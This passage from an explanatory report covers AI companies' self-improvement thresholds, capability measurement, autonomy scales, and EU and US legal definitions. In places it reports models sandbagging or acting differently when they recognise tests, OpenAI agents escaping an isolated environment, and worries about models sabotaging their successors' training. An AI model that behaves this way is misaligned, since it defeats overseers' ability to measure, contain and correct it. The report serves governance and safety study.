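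Anthropic's current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Its threshold covers systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of progress in AI capabilities doubles, research automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

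The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the first level for AI research if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. Google also sets alert levels below these thresholds as a safety margin.

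| Threshold | What the developer measures | Level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help to its researchers | A strong mid-career engineer for each researcher, compared with 2024 | Stricter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Automation of research, or pace of progress | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
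| Anthropic, replacement | Ability to do its researchers' work | All of them, at up to five times the cost | Security projects, full logging of AI development, alignment tests and a published risk report |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace of progress | Twice the earlier pace, with research automation a plausible cause | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of progress | Substantially faster than historical rates | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
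| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do a team's work | Any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security, and a safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, which would put a company just below Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's fivefold one. OpenAI's lagging indicator also comes very late, because after three months at five times the 2024 pace, a company would already have made 15 months of progress at the old rate. The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, is supposed to give an earlier warning, but OpenAI does not define the term. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that models already surpass people at some narrow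 tasks, so OpenAI needs to explain how a superhuman research scientist would be different.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were ready.

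Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed this general commitment. The policy now distinguishes between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are much more demanding. At the research threshold, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that not even its own chief executive could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

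Anthropic argues that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. This could well be true, though Anthropic acknowledges that it has not happened yet.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then delays as needed until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic then delays until its own safeguards are at least as good.

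In the most likely situation, which fits neither description, several companies have models of similar strength and nobody outside can be sure how good their safeguards are. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, but Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It has since delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to a December news report on a proposal by OpenAI, Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. The delay shows that a company can slow down without a binding commitment, but outsiders can no longer predict when it will.

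Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above a "medium risk".

### A threshold in use

OpenAI's clearest experience of reaching a Critical threshold came in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had critical cyber abilities. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The framework calls for a halt to further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, so the company had to decide how much development to stop.

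The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many projects involving Astra or cyber research also had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. New monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

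On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to reach this level in any category, and the company set out stronger safeguards for its release.

The threshold clearly had some effect, since a company in a close race gave up computing power and time. But it did not work quite as the framework describes, because OpenAI had to write the safeguards for Critical under pressure, when the model already existed and part of the work was continuing. A self-improvement threshold would leave less room for writing safeguards this late, because the model could be speeding up the company's research in the meantime.

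In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for acting, the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra. It also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement.

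By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced more of these practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a safety review before each new stage. During research, models now train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. OpenAI made these changes in response to the July break-in, but they do not set new thresholds for self-improvement, so those of April 2025 still appear to be in force.

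### Time horizons

A company has to measure what its models can do before it can apply a threshold. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Task length here means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model runs.

METR first has people with the right skills do a set of software and research tasks, which take from seconds to many hours, and records their times. It then has the model attempt each task, usually several times, and a program scores the results. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form,

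P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore only one hour. A company that wanted to leave a model unsupervised would care more about that figure, and probably about a much stricter one.

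METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Suppose, for example, that the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes nine out of ten of them. The horizon then lies beyond all the data, and its value depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The formula gives 144 hours if *b* is 1 and 48 hours if *b* is 2. If the model fails one more of the ten, the estimates drop to 64 and 32 hours.

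Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because each one takes skilled people weeks of paid work. In June 2026, METR published three different values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. A developer can't base a threshold on such values, but it can still conclude that the model is well beyond tasks of a few hours.

One of Anthropic's early benchmarks for autonomy was whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A test like this is useful while models fail it, because failure is evidence that they are below the threshold. Once they pass, the test can't show how far they are from replacing a researcher.

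### Research tasks and faster training code

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, comes closer to the work that the thresholds describe. It has seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. A task's starting solution scores 0 and a good reference solution scores 1, so METR can compare people and models on one scale.

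The result depended on the time allowed. With two hours, the best AI agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried many ideas quickly, but the experts made better use of extra time. Models are far stronger now, but a claim that one has outperformed researchers still means little unless it states the time limit.

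Anthropic uses a narrower task that is easy to repeat. The model receives a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors, and has to make it run faster without spoiling the result. Anthropic's models made the program run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

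This is a very large improvement in 11 months on a task that is clearly part of AI research. But speed-ups multiply, so six changes that each nearly double the speed are enough for a 52-fold speed-up. The program is also small and has a very clear measure of success. Choosing which experiments are worth running is a different kind of work, and if it takes up most of the research time, then by Amdahl's law faster code can't speed up research much.

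Testing whether a model can speed up a small training program is most useful as an early warning. A model that can't do this would almost certainly be unable to replace Anthropic's researchers, but even a 52-fold speedup doesn't show whether a model could replace them.

### Doubling the pace of progress

Because tests of individual abilities eventually stop being informative, Anthropic also considers the overall pace of AI progress. Its doubling criterion is met if AI capabilities as a whole improve as much in one year as they would have in two. Anthropic compares this progress with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such pace it has observed over at least three generations of models.

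Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth. If computing power still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, so research would have to produce three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling algorithmic progress would raise efficiency ninefold and effective compute 27-fold, which equals one and a half normal years of growth in effective compute.

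Anthropic has repeatedly revised the threshold's wording. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year, which some readers thought might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. Version 3.4 addresses a harder case, in which progress is steady or slowing but would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this case doesn't count, because growing difficulties might keep offsetting the help from AI. It describes the threshold as an attempt to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" and acknowledges that this has been difficult to put into practice.

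The latest wording is an improvement because it is close to a test of whether the reproduction number is above 1. Below 1, a doubled pace eventually levels off. But if AI did nearly all of a company's research and the pace had not doubled, the acceleration part of the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic would then have to rely on its other test, whether models could replace the research staff.

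Burtsev gives a reason to expect any measure of pace to react late. Just above the boundary, a lead in capability grows at a rate of about

*vσ*(*R* − 1)/(1 + *vσRτ*),

where, as before, *v* is the speed of progress, *σ* is how quickly research gets harder, *R* is the reproduction number and *τ* is the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. Suppose *vσ* is 1 per year, *R* is 1.1 and the delay is half a year. The rate is then 0.1/1.55, or about 6.5 percent a year, and the lead takes almost 11 years to double. Nobody could pick this out of a benchmark trend. A company can also double its pace with *R* below 1 simply by buying more computers, which is why Anthropic has to ask about causes. Burtsev recommends estimating the strength of the feedback directly over several generations of models, but existing benchmarks don't do this.

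### What the companies have concluded

In February 2026, Anthropic still had a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the policy required one only if the model had crossed the threshold.

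This was a sensible response to a test that no longer gave a clear answer. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the lower threshold. The new policy has a separate category for models that a company relies on heavily and that have wide access and a moderate ability to act secretly. It calls for safeguards against sabotage by these models well before a model can replace the whole research staff, mainly because Anthropic worries that they could manipulate how their successors are trained. It would therefore be partly unfair to say that Anthropic changed the threshold just as its models reached it. But the policy no longer has a threshold for AI research itself between heavy reliance and full replacement (or doubled progress), and Anthropic concedes that adding earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

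METR's November estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has since met the doubling criterion, because its confidence interval extends to both sides of 2.

OpenAI's public position on full automation is firmer. In September, it said that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. This fits its claim the same month to have built a research intern that works under human direction. The title "intern" doesn't settle whether the system meets OpenAI's High threshold, which depends on how much a model helps. An intern that does several days of a skilled researcher's work for everyone at the company could easily be more useful than a mid-career engineer.

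### Companies grade themselves

A company that declares it has reached its own threshold may have to spend a great deal on security or delay a product. At OpenAI, the company's leadership accepts or rejects recommendations from an internal advisory group, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

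The critique of OpenAI's red line found that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the report on GPT-5.5. Two organisations had checked biological risks and three had checked cyber risks. The critique proposes that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that OpenAI should specify in advance which safeguards the Critical threshold requires.

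In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, Transluce will check OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. This work should produce better evidence about how models behave, but as ITPro describes it, none of the four will judge whether OpenAI has reached its self-improvement thresholds.

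Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, see everything the law allows it to share, and publish their comments. However, a review is compulsory only when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be past the research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly judged a model to be below that threshold, the policy would not require the review that might correct the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, can still request a review, and METR's work this autumn shows that Anthropic sometimes allows close inspection when it doesn't have to.

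### Recognised tests and hidden ability

A model might behave differently because it recognises a test. For capability thresholds, the main worry is that it will perform worse than it could, which is known as sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should either find a testing method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability. The second option depends on how accurately they guess that limit.

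In a December article, OpenAI acknowledged that more capable models detect signs of an artificial test and adjust their behavior to what the developers seem to want. In one OpenAI study, models more inclined to reason about being tested heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases, so the effect doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI wants to combine fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for failures. It accepts that these agents' results depend on their access and resources, and don't show how common a failure is in practice.

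Even a fully cooperative model can score below its true ability if testers don't use methods that bring that ability out. Anthropic's review of its first year found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These techniques can greatly improve results. For example, a model that solves a problem in 20 percent of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

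Scaffolds create the same problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on coding tasks, so a developer who had tested the model only with the original scaffold would have thought it much further from any threshold than it was. Anthropic says its tests should match the effort of a determined adversary. That is the right standard for misuse, but tests for self-improvement should match the effort of the company's own researchers, who have better tools than most adversaries and strong reasons to keep improving them. A margin therefore has to cover improvements that people, or the models themselves, will make to the scaffold after the test.

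### A scale for everyone

Since each company uses its own tests, a regulator or a rival can't easily tell whether two models are equally close to danger. In the December proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Before its models passed each limit, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. At the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce these rules.

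They suggest basing the scale on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it gives the fragments that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *pₙ*)/*n*).

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model scores lower. Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, so it can still measure progress after models have solved every task in a test set.

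OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. Perplexity also has a serious weakness as a measure of self-improvement. A new scaffold doesn't change a model's predictions, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had the same perplexity with either of its scaffolds. A perplexity limit might restrain the training of larger models while missing most of what turns a model into a capable research agent.

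### Systems outside the laboratory

The maker of a small AI product could not use any of these thresholds to decide whether to take extra precautions, because the frameworks deal with the most severe harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million would be far too small to count. The companies can fairly reply that they wrote these documents for their own models and that other rules cover ordinary harms. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work.

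But a small group can also build a self-modifying scaffold around a model that a large company has tested. The company's threshold concerns the pace of research inside the company, which the group's work doesn't affect. If several laboratories then adopted the group's methods, their combined research could become self-sustaining, as in the earlier example of two laboratories, without any of them crossing its own threshold.

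The insurer with the claims sorter buys access to a model whose developer has tested it for research ability, and it may take the developer's safety report as assurance about its own product. Letting the sorter's labels trigger payments automatically brings the model no closer to any threshold in the table. The report would remain accurate, but it would still not cover customers who wrongly lose money.

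## Autonomy scales and legal definitions

The insurer changed its claims sorter's autonomy, which AI companies' thresholds for research ability don't measure. Researchers have therefore built separate scales for autonomy, and legislators have included autonomy in their definitions of AI.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their scale has five levels, each named after what the user still does. They illustrate the scale by imagining the same model, with the same tools, handling one request at every level. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

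1. **Operator:** The user plans the work and looks for reports. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked.
2. **Collaborator:** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. **Consultant:** The agent leads and asks the user which literature to explore. The user can comment or pause the work but can't take control.
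4. **Approver:** The agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires the user's permission.
5. **Observer:** The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch.

An older scale, by Morris and others, describes the AI's role instead of the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two scales. "A consultant-level agent" is ambiguous because the consultant is the AI at level 2 of the older scale and the user at level 3 of the newer one.

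### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can do).

They score efficacy by a system's control over its environment and the type of environment. A system with limited control scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it can affect the world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical objects. Intermediate control adds one to each of these scores, and comprehensive control adds two. A system that can only observe scores 0.

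AlphaGo scores 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game. A Waymo driverless car scores 4 for both. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for both, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3 for both.

The table applies both scales to four other systems. Neither paper rates these systems, so the placements are approximate.

| System | User's role | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
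|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Operator | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Route planner that displays routes | Operator | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Coding assistant | Operator to approver, depending on its settings | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Unattended research agent | Observer | 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 |

A toaster can set fire to a kitchen by itself, which a route planner can't do, so its efficacy score is plausible even though it matches the coding assistant's. The score leaves out how fast a system acts and how many copies are running. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their matrix as initial guidance and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility.

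The matrix also has no column for software that acts directly on other computers. Knight Capital's trading program, for example, moved no physical objects and didn't wait for a person to pass on its orders. The agents that OpenAI tested in July would have scored no more than 3 for efficacy inside the isolated environment OpenAI intended, but that score would have been wrong once they got out.

Neither scale measures whether a system improves itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, though, that adding tools, memory or reasoning to a model can change its profile considerably, and they recommend reassessing agents regularly as developers deploy them in new ways.

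### One model at several levels

The coding assistant has a range of roles in the table because its developer and user can choose among them without changing the model. It is at level 1 if it only suggests the next line of code. If it edits files and runs commands but asks before doing anything risky, the user is an approver. A user who turns off those requests and leaves the assistant unattended is close to being an observer.

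Capability still limits the choice of autonomy level. A company can run a poor coding model at level 5, but it will probably get a broken program. Feng and colleagues also worry that users who approve an agent's actions will stop paying attention and agree to everything, and that an agent with bad aims might exploit this to gain more freedom. They compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a single click of approval to do so. The second would look safer in a test without a user, but if somebody always clicks, the risks are similar.

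One proposal is to measure autonomy by running an agent on a set of tasks, first with no help and then with more help in each round, until it succeeds often enough. The less help it needs, the higher its level. This test shows when an agent depends on approval, but the result also depends on the agent's capability. An incompetent agent built to run alone would fail the first round and so not be rated level 5, although it might need watching more than any other.

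### How the AI Act defines an AI system

The European Union's AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with ..." and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system has an objective, stated or not, and infers from its input what to produce. Its outputs, such as forecasts, text, suggestions or decisions, must be able to affect the physical or digital world.

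*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains how to read this definition. The European Commission approved the draft on 6 February 2025 and issued the final version that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

The definition requires autonomy, but only a small amount. A program that waits for someone to type in data still qualifies if it produces an output that the person didn't exactly specify, so a level 1 system can have enough autonomy. A more autonomous system may need more human oversight, but it isn't legally more of an AI system.

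Adaptiveness means that a system's behavior changes as it learns during use. The word "may" makes this optional, so a model with fixed weights can meet the definition. The definition has no separate category for systems that improve themselves, and it doesn't depend on the ability to change, which the toaster argument treats as the main dividing line.

What separates AI from ordinary software is mainly inference, which in the Commission's reading includes learning from data and reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. The guidelines describe four kinds of system that fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer in a narrow way:

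- **Aids to mathematical optimisation**, such as a learned approximation that speeds up an established weather simulation.
- **Basic data processing**, such as a spreadsheet, or a dashboard that displays sales without recommending anything.
- **Classical heuristics**, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with hand-written rules.
- **Simple prediction**, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

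Whether software counts as an AI system under the definition depends on how it was built, regardless of the harm it could do. A spam filter trained on labelled messages qualifies, and the guidelines use one as an example. AlphaZero should qualify because it learned to play, while a chess program with hand-written rules does not. A route planner may or may not qualify, depending on whether it has learned to predict traffic or uses a standard search. Knight's program would probably fall outside the definition, despite the damage it did, because it followed rules that programmers had written.

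Some of the exclusions are hard to apply. The guidelines list linear and logistic regression, both standard statistical methods, among the optimisation methods that excluded systems may speed up or approximate. They also treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. A council that uses an old regression formula to score families might argue that it is exempt, although fitting the formula to data is much like training a spam filter. The day after the Commission approved the draft guidelines, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about them in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

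According to the European Commission, the Act imposes no duties for the vast majority of AI systems. The exceptions are banned practices, high-risk uses, and certain systems that must be transparent about being AI or about what they generate. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amending law, in force since 27 July, that postpones the duties for high-risk systems. The Act's treatment of most simple software is therefore consistent with the view that such software does not need rules for advanced AI.

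Under the guidelines, a recommendation becomes a decision when software applies it automatically. The insurer's change therefore turns the claims sorter's recommendations into decisions, but the sorter was already an AI system under the definition and remains one. Any new duties would depend on what the insurer uses the sorter for.

### Systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, which comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the economy or society. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which incorporates the July 2026 amendments,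 still gave this figure in late November.

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model lacks the relevant capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

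Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model. The list includes the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computing used, and whether the model handles text, images or other material. It also includes benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Annex presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission can therefore consider some of what a scaffold adds, but only by examining models one at a time.

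The rules are less clear about a model that a company never releases. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This could exempt a model that a company keeps for its own AI research, where recursive self-improvement seems most likely to begin. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* tells providers to notify the Commission while they are developing a model with systemic risk. It is unclear how this would apply to a model that the company never intends to sell.

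### Three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks. The laws place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of December 2026, only California's law is in effect. The amended New York law and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027.

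These laws mainly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois is the first state to also require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The other states' definitions are almost identical.

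The state laws cover the training and use of models inside a company more clearly than the European definition does. The Illinois bill covers anyone who trains a frontier model or starts to train one, whether or not they have released it. California requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Internal use could include having a model do AI research, but none of the three laws uses self-improvement to define which models it covers.

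A federal executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without specifying an amount of computing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the order left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

### Counting the computing power

A simple rule gives the approximate computing needed to train a language model:

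training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction. It then does about four more per parameter to work out how each parameter should change.

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

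The table gives the results for larger models trained on the same data.

| Parameters | Training FLOP | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the states' 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The rule matches one of the Commission's examples. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the calculation should count only the weights in use.

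The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy half the time does 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on chips of roughly this speed come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Crowell & Moring report that only a few models now exceed 10²⁶, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

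### What training compute misses

A scaffold needs no training, so it adds nothing to the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's legal position would have been the same with the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold as with the original one, even though the model scored much higher with the evolved scaffold.

Under EU rules, a company that modifies another company's model may take on a provider's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice what it took to train the smaller model. A modification using far less compute could still add a dangerous skill.

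The legal total also omits the compute used to run a model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 30,000 agents each producing a million tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model would need 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the training compute. Including this would hardly change the total, but a group that size can try many approaches and share what works, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It would be more useful for a regulator to know how many agents are running and what they can access.

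Training also keeps getting more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model as capable as the 400-billion-parameter one would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two, which is below the EU's threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) also identifies a problem with distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. This can give the small model abilities that would otherwise have taken much more computing.

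Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when such changes make it necessary, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones available, which is a reason to raise the threshold as the best models improve. If the concern is a fixed ability, such as doing AI research unaided, greater efficiency is a reason to lower it. The Commission listed a review among its 2026 priorities, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that it had not committed to an update.

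The remaining gap concerns small specialised models. The EU uses 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that models built only for tasks such as transcription, weather forecasting or games are excluded even above that figure. This is sensible for a weather model, but a program that only designed better neural networks could also escape the rules for general-purpose models, however much it sped up AI research.

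### The red line on self-improvement

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...", which includes building new systems at least as capable as itself. The other four red lines cover seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and deceiving developers or regulators about these abilities.

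The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, and countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically. At a meeting in Venice that September, participants also proposed international agreements on emergency preparedness (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024).

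No binding law or international agreement appears to have adopted the self-improvement line by December 2026. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models among possible systemic risks, but the Act's list of banned practices doesn't include either. The three state laws require developers to manage and disclose risks, but don't ban self-copying or training other models.

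The closest international step came in May 2024, when 27 countries and the EU agreed at a summit in Seoul to work on thresholds for severe risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that companies also promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The promise was voluntary, and Anthropic has since dropped its own general commitment to pause.

The proposed line would need narrower wording to become law. Read literally, it forbids a learning thermostat, because nobody approves each change to the heating schedule. It also forbids the ability to improve without approval, even if a system never uses it, so an agent that can write training code and has access to enough processors might already be over the line while idle.

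It is also unclear what counts as "approval". On Feng and colleagues' scale, the red line would rule out self-improvement in which the user only observes. Having the user act as an approver might be enough, although the word "assistance" suggests that people should also do some of the work. If the approver agrees to every change without understanding it, a company could follow the wording while losing the control that the line is meant to protect.

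### Bright lines and graded duties

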